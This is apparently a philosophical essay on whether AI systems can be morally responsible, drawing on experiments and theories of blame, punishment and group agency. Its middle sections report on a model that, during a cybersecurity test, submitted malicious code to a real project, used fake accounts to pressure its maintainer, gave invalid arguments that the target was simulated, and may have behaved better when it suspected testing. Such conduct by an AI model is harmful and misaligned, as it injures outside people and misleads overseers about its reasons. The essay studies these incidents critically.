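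All four models are now old, and newer ones seem to cope better with simple rewording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten dilemmas, each worded two ways. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for nine or ten of the dilemmas. Madur also varied details about the people involved, such as race, religion or occupation. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed at least one verdict in three of ten of these cases, but in only one of ten when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The samples are very small, and Madur wrote all the dilemmas, so the results are weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

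A model can also be consistent without being receptive. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to argue consistently about moral questions. After training, its verdicts stayed the same when the order of presentation changed. But when researchers gave it the two sides of a quarrel separately, it still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%.

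A program that always replied that no one was at fault would give the same answer however a case was reworded. To show that it recognises reasons, a model must also change its verdict when the important facts change in a way that warrants it, and most of these experiments deliberately keep those facts the same.

### An attack that continued

Most of the evidence about acting on reasons comes from an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave several models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally limit what such models will do.

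According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and AISI as accepting that its test design had partly enabled it.

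While doing this, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. If it had good grounds for believing this, the knowledge condition would excuse it, as it excuses Oedipus. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether it had such grounds.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks it periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet so that no one could be harmed. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and about what the exercise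 allowed.

After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every trial. The researchers then added a section with instructions not to attack, and the model attacked in three of 25 trials.

Six of the seven models tested in this way often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

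This can be compared to weakness of will, where someone knows that an act is wrong and does it anyway. Another possibility is that the model recognises the harm when someone raises it but doesn't notice it while working on something else. Semler's thesis, written before the incident, describes a chatbot that can classify a breach of a norm as moral on request but misses the same feature in the middle of a conversation. Semler thinks such a system would have moral concepts without being sensitive to moral considerations. When models went through with the attack, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model, which suggests that they often didn't notice it. But Anthropic's published report on the model, *Claude Fable 5*, discusses other reckless actions by Mythos 5 and describes analyses of its internal states, which indicate that it is aware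 that such actions are transgressive while it carries them out.

It isn't obvious what Fischer and Ravizza should conclude about Mythos 5. It recognises the moral reason when asked, and it is at least weakly reactive, because an explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 trials. By their standard, an agent that can react to one reason can react to others. But they apply their requirements to the process that led to the act, and Mythos 5 may use different processes to answer a direct question and to run a long attack. The same network does both, just as the same brain is involved when someone calmly gives an opinion about violence and when he loses his temper. Critics have long complained that Fischer and Ravizza don't explain when two processes count as the same, and the conclusion about Mythos 5 depends on that.

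### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 other simulated exercises in which a model could attack someone outside its task. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave when it did not. The Opus and Mythos models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
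|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but only Opus 5.5 looks restrained. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would fail, which is not a moral reason.

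The Anthropic models that came after Mythos 5 did much better, which might show that engineers can train a model to act on moral reasons. But these models also suspected that someone was testing their conduct more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better values, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how to explain it. Someone who is honest only when he thinks his employer is watching does respond to reasons, but they are self-interested ones. The evidence on GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem, because its attacks may be weaker evidence of what it would do to real people, given that in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

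The category "out of scope or harmful" also combines a reason based on obedience (the rules of the exercise don't allow the action) with a moral one (the action would hurt the maintainer). Researchers could test which reason affects a model's behavior by running some exercises whose rules permit an attack on an innocent person and others whose rules forbid something harmless.

### Reasons given and reasons acted on

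Mythos 5's stated reason for its attack was that its target wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues think this was "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached the conclusion that let it finish its task rather than the one the evidence supported. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model, including less capable ones from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the target was simulated.

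The experiment with the summary also tests whether this was the real reason. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, convincing it otherwise should have stopped the attacks. They continued at the same rate, even though the model's answers to questions showed that it had taken in the new information. So the stated reason probably did not cause the attacks, though this isn't conclusive, because in some runs the model dismissed the information in the summary and kept claiming that the target was simulated. Anthropic found similar bias in several other incidents involving its models. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions, as well as to failures in its own security.

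Researchers had noticed the problem in much simpler settings. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and explained their choices without mentioning the pattern.

Models' moral explanations seem less stable than their moral verdicts. Madur asked each model to name the ethical theory behind its verdict. Letting the model reason first changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of the dilemmas and the theory in 9% to 19%. Even when Madur only repeated a question, the theory varied more than the verdict. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that someone shouldn't lie, so a model may have good reasons for its verdict and be bad at naming them. Or it may reach the verdict first and then name a theory that played no part in it.

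People can quite easily change the reasons a model gives for its choices. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained three small models further on about 2,900 examples of rules about fairness and cheating. One version of each model learned to follow the rules and another learned to break them. When given dilemmas, such as an assistant discovering that its user is hiding an addiction from a partner, the models trained to break rules justified their choices by self-interest and avoiding trouble, whereas the original models had appealed to safety and openness. A few lines of instruction could override either pattern. In all three models, the stated reasons also diverged systematically from the action the model chose.

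Nguyen and colleagues still think such rationales are useful for holding developers to account, because an auditor can trace them back to the training data. That is a good use for them, but a rationale used this way is evidence about the developers' choices and doesn't make the model answerable for its own choices.

A model might report its reasons more accurately if it could observe its own internal activity. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can do this by planting a known concept in a model's internal activity and asking whether it detected anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, identified the concept about a fifth of the time. This is more than one would expect of a system that only repeats what people say about their minds, but an agent that could report its reasons only one time in five would be unreliable. Detecting a planted concept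 is also easier than identifying the reasons for an action.

### How far Semler's verdict still holds

Semler concluded in January 2025 that existing systems have only minimal moral competence. Part of the argument rests on experiments in which models from 2023 and 2024 failed to multiply long numbers, struggled with two-step questions, and gave up correct answers when a user objected with a bad argument. Semler took these failures to show that the models couldn't reason well enough to understand morality. Current models reason far better, so the evidence about arithmetic and two-step questions no longer supports the verdict. The results in *Consistency Is Not Validity* suggest that giving in to users remains more of a concern.

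Semler's other argument applies however capable the models are. Developers often train a chatbot by having people rank its possible answers and adjusting it to produce answers that people would rank highly. Semler compares a chatbot trained this way to a man who refrains from telling a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He does the right thing, but not for a moral reason. Similarly, a chatbot that declines to write something racist is at best responding to what its raters preferred, and it would have given racist answers if they had preferred those.

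This argument moves too quickly from how a habit began to what it now aims at. Children also learn to share because adults praise them for it, and many would have learned worse habits from worse adults. Semler replies that children later become able to reflect on what they have learned, while systems trained in this way do not seem able to. The AISI study offers some evidence on each side. Opus 5 sometimes stopped to weigh the risk of harming real people, and in most runs where it held back, it described the attack as out of scope or harmful. Mythos 5 could also state the moral objection but pursued its task anyway, as one would expect if training had taught it to value success above everything else. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, but they lacked the training details that could confirm it.

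The systems have therefore become much better at moral reasoning since Semler wrote, but it is still unclear whether they act for moral reasons. Better reasoning makes this harder to judge, because a model that can explain exactly why an attack is wrong can also produce better excuses for it.

### Lapses and incapacities

People also fail some of these tests. They tend to prefer harm by omission to harm by action, although less strongly than the models in Cheung's experiments. They are also less willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they have to push the victim themselves, and *A moral Turing test* found the same pattern in two older language models. Some philosophers think that pushing someone really is worse, in which case their reluctance isn't a failure. People are also very good at finding reasons why what they want to do is acceptable.

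Semler considers the objection that holding machines to a higher standard than people is unfair, and answers that human imperfection differs from a machine's incapability. People often ignore moral reasons, but there is strong evidence that they can respond to them in a wide range of situations. This is a good answer if the machine is incapable, but a failed test doesn't establish that, just as a man's affair doesn't establish that he is unable to keep a promise. The 22 trials in which Mythos 5 obeyed the instruction not to attack count against the simplest version of the incapability claim, that nothing could have stopped it from attacking.

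Passing every test would not establish that a machine deserves blame, either. One of Véliz's moral zombies would give the same verdict however the question was worded, would stop when it learned that its target was a real person, and would accurately explain why. Véliz would still deny that it was responsible, because it has never felt anything. Hakli and Mäkelä would also deny that a robot that passed was responsible, because of where its goals came from. A functionalist would disagree with them about whether the machine was responsible, even while agreeing about everything it did.

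Investigators can replay Mythos 5's decision as often as they like, changing one fact at a time, so they know more about what would have stopped it than a court knows about almost any defendant. Courts convict people on much less evidence because they assume that an ordinary adult can deserve blame. Whether a machine can deserve blame is still disputed, and replaying its decisions can't settle that question.

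## Blame and punishment: what they are for and how people use them on machines

Hospitals, courts and armies have to decide how to treat machines before philosophers agree on whether a machine can deserve blame. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, therefore propose that philosophers ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as blaming someone for an accident. They think this question should replace the questions of what a moral agent is and whether a machine could be one.

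They think the old debate is stuck partly because its participants mean so many different things by "moral agent" that they often don't really disagree. They also doubt that the dispute between the standard and functionalist views matters much in practice. Even if moral agency requires consciousness, people can only judge whether others are conscious from what they observe, so the two sides might treat the same machine in the same way. This last step is too quick, as is Tollon's argument about other minds, because the same behaviour can be much better evidence of feeling in a child than in a machine.

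The new question raises what Behdadi and Munthe call the demarcation problem. Suppose a hospital decides that its inquiries should blame only those who can feel remorse. This rules out the program that ranked the woman with the heart attack too low, but it also rules out a surgeon who has never felt remorse. If the hospital instead requires the ability to explain a decision and do better next time, it could blame the surgeon, and perhaps a language model too. Behdadi and Munthe don't know how serious the problem is, and they allow that it may be right to stop blaming some of the people we now blame.

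Some philosophers would hold machines responsible only because doing so serves a social purpose. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether the same reasoning would let people hold infants responsible whenever it was useful. Most people would refuse, because infants don't deserve it. So anyone who wants to blame machines for practical reasons has to explain why it doesn't matter whether the machines deserve blame.

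### Punishing something that cannot suffer

The best-known argument against holding a machine responsible comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which is about weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon commits a war crime, someone might suggest that the weapon itself is responsible. Sparrow rejects this for roughly the following reasons:

1. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a fit object of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward.
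2. Nothing is a fit object of punishment unless it is at least conceivable that someone could punish it.
3. Nothing counts as punishment unless its object suffers.
4. No machine that anyone is likely to build soon can suffer.
5. So, for the foreseeable future, no one can hold a machine morally responsible.

Step 3 needs the most defence. Sparrow imagines a weapon that earns wages and spends them on projects of its own. A court could dock its wages, lock it up, send shocks through the sensors that register damage, or destroy it. This might satisfy people's wish for revenge, but he denies that it would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move us. A grieving relative would take no comfort from hearing that the machine's gears were short of oil, or that it hadn't been able to play chess online. For the treatment to count as punishment, we would also have to feel that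 we had seriously wronged the machine and owed it compensation if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow believes no machine will ever meet this standard, though he doesn't try to prove it. He also thinks an army would have no use for one that did. Armies want such weapons to avoid risking their soldiers' lives, but a machine that could suffer like this would itself be a soldier, and its death would matter as much as a human soldier's.

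The argument works better for punishment than for blame. Suppose an accountant who can't feel distress because of a brain injury steals from a charity, knowing what this will do to the people it helps. Prison wouldn't make him suffer, but it is hard to believe that he doesn't deserve blame. Sparrow could answer that prison would still deprive him of things he wants, and that this is suffering enough. But then frustrating a machine's goals might also be enough, and Sparrow doesn't think it is.

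Someone who thinks punishment is meant to prevent further harm will reject step 3. A court can prevent harm by taking a dangerous weapon out of service, whether or not this matters to the weapon. That would make the weapon accountable, but premise (2), that no artificial system can be morally responsible, is about whether such a system can deserve blame or punishment.

### A desire for retribution with no fit target

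Even if Sparrow is right, people may still want to see someone punished. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that this will cause trouble of its own. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. As robots take over more work they will cause more harm, and people will look to the robots or to their makers. But the robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and in many cases the makers neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. The result is a *retribution gap* between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves. (For military robots, Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls a similar worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.)

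Danaher gives several kinds of evidence that people have this desire. They readily see an event as some agent's doing, even when it isn't. They will accept a loss to punish someone who breaks a group's rules, and brain studies suggest that they enjoy it. Some say they favour punishment because it deters crime, but in practice they tend to match the punishment to how bad the act was and how much the offender was to blame.

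Compensation is an easier problem, because the law can make a company pay without finding anyone at fault. That won't satisfy people who want a culprit. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people called for individual bankers to suffer, not just for their banks to pay fines. When a robot causes harm, there may be no one in the banker's position. A large team builds the robot, partly from ready-made code, and training leads it to do things no one on the team expected. Each member may deserve a little blame, but the total may not match the harm.

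A strict retributivist could say that there is no gap, since no one who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries about what people will do when their desire to punish goes unsatisfied. They may try to punish a programmer who did nothing very wrong, or lose trust in courts that offer them no one to punish. He also thinks people might listen more to opponents of retribution once it has obviously stopped working.

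Perhaps people will simply punish the robots. Danaher recalls an episode of the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty beats his car with a branch after it breaks down. Early studies found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it worked more autonomously, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. People also held robots more responsible the more human the robots looked. A robot's appearance has nothing to do with whether it deserves blame, but a manufacturer might make robots look human so that customers blame them and not the company.

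### What blame does when the target is a machine

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that whether it makes sense to blame something is a separate question from whether it is blameworthy. They leave open whether machines can be blameworthy. They argue that blaming people does several valuable things, and that if blaming a machine would do enough of them, people have some reason to blame it. Their argument covers only machines that are intentional agents in List's minimal sense, which excludes things like vending machines.

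Retribution is the only function of blame that Altehenger and Menges give up for machines. Most people find blame unpleasant, but a machine without feelings can't, and there is little reason to think it has desires that blame would frustrate. They don't regard this as a loss, because they see nothing good in harming the guilty for its own sake.

Blame also changes how people behave. It could change a machine too, if a supervisor reprogrammed the machine in response to complaints or the machine learned from them directly. Altehenger and Menges expect machines to respond to blame better than people do in some respects, because a machine that has learned its lesson won't give in to temptation, and a well-programmed one won't try to shift the blame. This now looks too optimistic, because Mythos 5 kept attacking a software project even after taking in the evidence that its target was a real person,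 and made a series of bad arguments that he wasn't.

When someone blames a friend for a cruel joke, they start a conversation in which the friend can explain, apologise and ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges thought the systems of their day couldn't take part because they couldn't explain their decisions. Today's models can produce long explanations and apologies, although the explanations may have little to do with what caused the decisions. But people also discuss the crimes of long-dead slaveholders, who can't reply, and these discussions help them recognise moral reasons and act better. Similarly, pedestrians can talk with each other about what is wrong with a self-driving car that puts its passengers' hurry before other people's safety.

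Those pedestrians are also protesting. By blaming the car, they publicly assert that their safety matters, even if the car can't understand this. They show bystanders which norms they accept and anyone the car has hurt that they are on the victim's side. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. Many people who saw this would want to object immediately, whether or not the robot could understand the objection.

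The slaveholders are not a very good parallel, though. They could understand that they were doing wrong, which is a large part of why it still makes sense to protest against what they did. If the car could never have understood anything, protesting against it is more like protesting against a dangerous junction, where the real target is the council. A customer who shouts at the robot waiter may likewise be angry with whoever trained it.

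The remaining function of blame comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that blaming someone means recognizing that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitude to them accordingly. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system replacing Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Its users train it to put the staff plan before its other jobs. After working well for a long time, it starts to neglect the plan and hunt for bargains online, which leads to quarrels and unnecessary dismissals. The users decide to stop relying on it and order a new one. Altehenger and Menges consider this a way of blaming the system, just as donors might blame Greenpeace by giving less after one of its activists parachuted into a football stadium and injured two spectators.

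People also stop relying on a barometer that is often wrong, and no one would call that blame. Altehenger and Menges would say that the system had the wrong priorities, whereas a barometer has none. That difference is real if the system is an intentional agent. Even so, the users might feel only that they had bought a bad product.

Altehenger and Menges conclude that people have a *pro tanto* reason to blame machines, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. The most important reason against it is that blaming the machine may distract from a designer or company that deserves the blame, and they accept that it is sometimes right to blame only the company. But sometimes no one else is at fault, or the real culprit is absent and a victim needs someone to speak up at once.

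They also answer the question about infants. Undeserved blame is normally unfair because it hurts the person blamed, and blame doesn't seem to hurt machines. If so, people may blame a machine that doesn't deserve it without treating it unjustly. This is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to reject premise (2), because it relies on machines lacking something that makes blame matter to people.

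### How much the practice demands

Other philosophers think we can learn what responsibility is from the practice of blame. They follow P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that responsibility has to be understood through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. On one reading of Strawson, being responsible depends on the practice of holding people responsible, so the practice doesn't have to match any prior fact about who is responsible.

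Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, takes this approach to machines. He uses David Shoemaker's theory that responsibility has several forms. Attributability concerns the agent's character, answerability concerns the agent's judgments about reasons, and accountability (in a narrower sense than openness to sanction) concerns the agent's regard for others. A machine might have one of these features without the rest. For example, a medical program that weighs reasons for and against a treatment might be responsible in the answerability sense, even if it has no regard for anyone.

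Tigard's claim is narrower than it may seem. In a follow-up, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (Tigard, 2021), he says that machines are not similar enough to people to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility, but that our attitudes and practices can adapt to new kinds of agent. A defender of premise (2) can agree, since no one denied that people could invent a form of responsibility that suits machines.

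Gogoshin goes further and argues that the practice requires much less of *people* than philosophers think. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents him. Gogoshin points out that the resentment gives the man an unpleasant experience, which he will want to avoid next time, but doesn't teach him why breaking his promise was wrong, because he already knew he should keep it. Blame and praise train behaviour in this way, but they can't directly make anyone more responsive to moral reasons. They may even draw attention away from those reasons, if the man helps next time only to avoid a scene.

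The practice is also a poor way to detect motives, because people can see what others do but not why, and they rarely ask for reasons when someone has behaved well. They often praise a man who helped only to impress his friends. Gogoshin concludes that being responsible, in this practice, means being able to behave reliably in line with moral norms. If engineers can build a robot with that ability, it will be responsible by the standard that people apply to each other, and a higher standard would also exclude many people.

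The friend can't see the man's motives, but he cares about them. If he learned that the man had stayed because someone in the bar had collapsed, the friend would stop resenting him, despite having carried all the boxes himself. Similarly, a history exam records only what pupils write, but its purpose is to find out what they understand. Gogoshin also accepts an odd consequence of her standard, that adults who consistently break moral rules lack the capacity to keep them. A lifelong swindler would then not be responsible for his frauds, while a robot that had never cheated anyone would be a responsible agent.

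Gogoshin concedes that a robot couldn't give people everything they want from blame. It can't feel guilty, so blaming it might create a "blame vacuum" and lead people to look for scapegoats. But she observes that victims often can't get what they want from human wrongdoers either, including some who struggle with addiction or mental illness. She proposes that social institutions take responsibility for those who can't, and give their victims some form of redress. Such institutions could also deal with robots.

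### How people divide the blame

If responsibility depends on how people treat each other, it matters how they treat machines. Recent experiments suggest that machines do not simply take over the blame that would otherwise fall on people. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated how much an AI system, its user and its developer had each caused a harm and were to blame for it. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI system's. The drop in the user's ratings was significant when the AI system had medium agency and smaller when it had low agency. Participants also judged a developer who had ignored evaluation results for profit much like one who had never carried out any evaluations.

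So people don't seem to divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone in the story. The user and the developer split some of the blame, while the machine is blamed separately. This is mildly reassuring if you fear that blaming machines will let companies off. But that comparison added a developer, not a machine, so it doesn't directly test whether blaming a machine reduces people's blame.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) looks at teams in which two members are jointly responsible for an error. When one member was a person and the other an AI system, participants shifted responsibility towards the person, even when they were that person themselves. If the same happens in hospitals, the nurse who didn't check the program's ranking may get more than her share of the blame, and may agree that she deserves it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in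 this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

Machines can also make it easier for people to do wrong. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published 13 studies in *Nature*, with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they gave a machine explicit rules for what to report, about 75% were honest. When they only set the machine's goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

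Köbis and colleagues also let people write instructions in ordinary language, either for other people or for language models. Participants didn't always ask the models to cheat more than they asked other people to. But the models, which are now old, were far more likely than people were to carry out fully dishonest instructions, and explicit prohibitions usually reduced this without stopping it.

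These studies suggest that people cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without explicitly telling it to. They measured cheating, so they don't show whether the participants felt less to blame. Someone who sets the goal to maximum profit can guess what the machine will report, and could easily have chosen otherwise, so she meets both the knowledge and control conditions. If others then blame the machine, they give her the excuse she wanted, which surely outweighs the reason that Altehenger and Menges offer for blaming machines.

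### What earlier experiments found

Research on how people blame machines goes back at least to the 2004 and 2006 robot studies that Danaher cites. Bertram Malle and colleagues later proposed a theory of blame in which people first ask whether an agent caused a bad outcome and whether it meant to. If it didn't mean to, they ask whether it should have prevented the outcome and whether it could have. In 2015 Malle and colleagues published experiments about a runaway train that would kill several people unless someone diverted it towards one person. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more for doing nothing.

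Later results appear to conflict. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car and killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed whichever one it was more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm by generative AI, cites another experiment in which participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. It also describes research using stories based on real AI failures. When a story included a moral violation, participants judged the AI system's actions to be more wrong, but their view of the organisation, the programmers and the users didn't change.

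The stories differ in too many ways for anyone to say how much people blame machines in general. Blame depends on who else was involved, whether they also made a mistake, and what people expected of the machine. Answers also depend on what people are asked. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, respondents in one study held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

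In 2021 Gabriel Lima and colleagues reported that participants in two studies, with 3,559 participants, wanted to punish AI systems and robots for causing harm, even though they attributed hardly any mental states to them. The same participants did not believe that punishment would deter the machines or give them what they deserved. They were also unwilling to grant machines the property or physical independence that punishment could take away. These results support Danaher's prediction that people will want retribution and not find it, and they concern machines directly, whereas most of his own evidence is about how people punish each other.

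Lima's participants wanted a punishment that they themselves said would achieve nothing, which is a reason not to read too much into what people want. In 1386 a court in the Norman town of Falaise had a sow hanged for killing a child, and no one now thinks that this made the sow responsible. Experiments can show how a practice of blaming works and what harm it does, for instance whether nurses get blame that belongs to a manufacturer, but they can't show that the blame is deserved. Someone who thinks that the practice determines who deserves blame might object that desert can't depend on anything else. But they presumably mean a practice that people would still accept after thinking it over, and Lima's participants had already found reasons to doubt theirs.

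The same caution applies to comparisons between machines and companies. In 2021 Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 people a story in which a person, an organised group or a robot knowingly risks causing serious harm. In some versions the harm happened and in others it didn't. The participants blamed all three agents to a similar degree and credited them with similar states of mind. Even when they could say that the robot only "knew" about the risk figuratively, they tended not to. They blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may sense the danger of letting the humans behind the robot escape blame.

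This experiment shows that people are ready to treat a robot much as they treat a group. It doesn't follow that robots deserve blame because groups do, since people might be wrong about either. To find out, we would have to look at what a company has that could make it responsible, and whether a machine could have it too.

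## The comparison with companies and other group agents

When a company's drilling ruins a coastline, people blame the company as well as its managers. Yet a company is artificial. Its founders set it up for a purpose, and few people think it feels anything. If a company can deserve blame, then neither being artificial nor lacking consciousness prevents a machine from deserving it too. Premise (2), that no artificial system can be morally responsible, would then lose two of its main supports.

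This reply works only if the company itself is responsible, as distinct from the people in it. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised collective can meet the definition of an agent that Dai applied to language models, with beliefs and goals that none of its members shares. They call such a collective a *group agent*. Someone who says that Microsoft wants higher profits may just mean that its managers and shareholders want them, but List and Pettit think such statements are often about the company itself.

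### A purchase that every member rejects

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines the employees who own a workplace deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a device that protects them against electric shocks. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device would work, and they can all bear the loss of pay. Three members vote as follows.

| Question | Member A | Member B | Member C | Majority |
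|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the device work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we buy it? | No | No | No | No |

Each condition wins by two votes to one. But every member rejects the purchase, because each thinks a different condition fails.

If the members vote directly on the purchase, they reject it unanimously. The workshop's views are then inconsistent, because it accepts all three conditions but rejects the purchase they jointly require. If the members vote only on the conditions and the decision follows from the results, the workshop is consistent but buys something that no member wants to buy. Pettit calls this choice the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already found a version of it in courts, where most of the judges may agree that there was a contract, and most that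 the defendant's conduct would have breached it, while only one judge accepts both. List and Pettit proved that no ordinary voting rule can guarantee both that a group follows its members' views on every question and that its own views are consistent.

Few groups vote on a list of conditions in one meeting, but the same problem can build up over time. In January the members vote not to borrow money, in March to replace an old machine, and in June not to raise their prices, with a different majority each time. If they can pay for the machine only by borrowing or raising prices, the workshop has to reverse one of these decisions, not necessarily the latest. Pettit argues that a group with a lasting purpose is bound to put consistency first, which he calls "collectivizing reason".

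If the workshop does this by voting only on the conditions, no way of counting or weighting its members' views on the purchase can reliably produce its own view. In the table, all three members are against buying the device, but the workshop is for it. If all three had thought the danger trivial, they would still have been against buying it, but the first condition would have failed and the workshop would have been against it too. The workshop's view would have changed while its members' views on the purchase stayed the same. Its view still depends on its members, but through all their views about the conditions taken together.

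A sceptic could say that this "view" is only the output of a voting rule. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, answers that we can't explain what some groups do without treating them as agents. He takes this as good but provisional evidence that they are agents, and later reasons the same way about machines. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by their pursuit of profit, and political scientists explain the Cold War as a contest between states with aims and beliefs. The argument doesn't cover every collection of people. Treating the pedestrians on a street as an agent explains nothing, and even strikers who cooperate well are still acting as individuals.

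Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, considers the strongest objection to be that of the philosopher Manuel Velasquez. Velasquez holds that a corporation's acts always originate in its members. Only they have beliefs and intentions in the literal sense, because only they have conscious minds, and a group has them merely "as if". The discursive dilemma doesn't refute him. It rules out the easiest way of explaining groups away, which is to say that a group believes something whenever most of its members do, but a voting rule can depart from the members' wishes without having a mind. Fourie accordingly lists the legal agency of companies as conventional but their moral agency as "contested". (The moral agency of an AI system does worse, and counts as "controversial".)

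### Who answers for the purchase

Suppose the workshop buys the device, and it catches fire and burns a visitor. Each member can truthfully say they opposed buying it. If the visitor is right to blame someone, it may seem that only the workshop itself is left to blame.

This is too quick. Each condition passed by a single vote, so any of the three members could have stopped the purchase by changing one "yes" to a "no". That would have meant voting against what they believed, which partly excuses them, but they had all agreed to decide this way. The members therefore bear some responsibility, and the question is whether their combined responsibility is enough.

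The answer depends partly on how strict a test we use. On one definition, someone is responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it, whatever anyone else did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, show how easily this leaves no one responsible. Two factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish in a river. If both dump their waste at the same time, neither counts as responsible, since the other's waste would have killed the fish anyway. Most people will think the definition is at fault, because "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse.

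Hardly anyone can guarantee the result of a vote, so Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use a weaker test. They ask, as Jiang and Naumov report, whether a person failed to do whatever would have been most effective in preventing the outcome. They proved that if a procedure for decisions like the workshop's has no responsibility gaps and doesn't fragment responsibility, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines what the group decides. A procedure fragments responsibility, roughly, if it makes different people responsible for different parts of an outcome. In the workshop, A and C carried the vote on the danger, B and C the vote on the device, and A and B the vote on pay, so no one was in the majority on all three.

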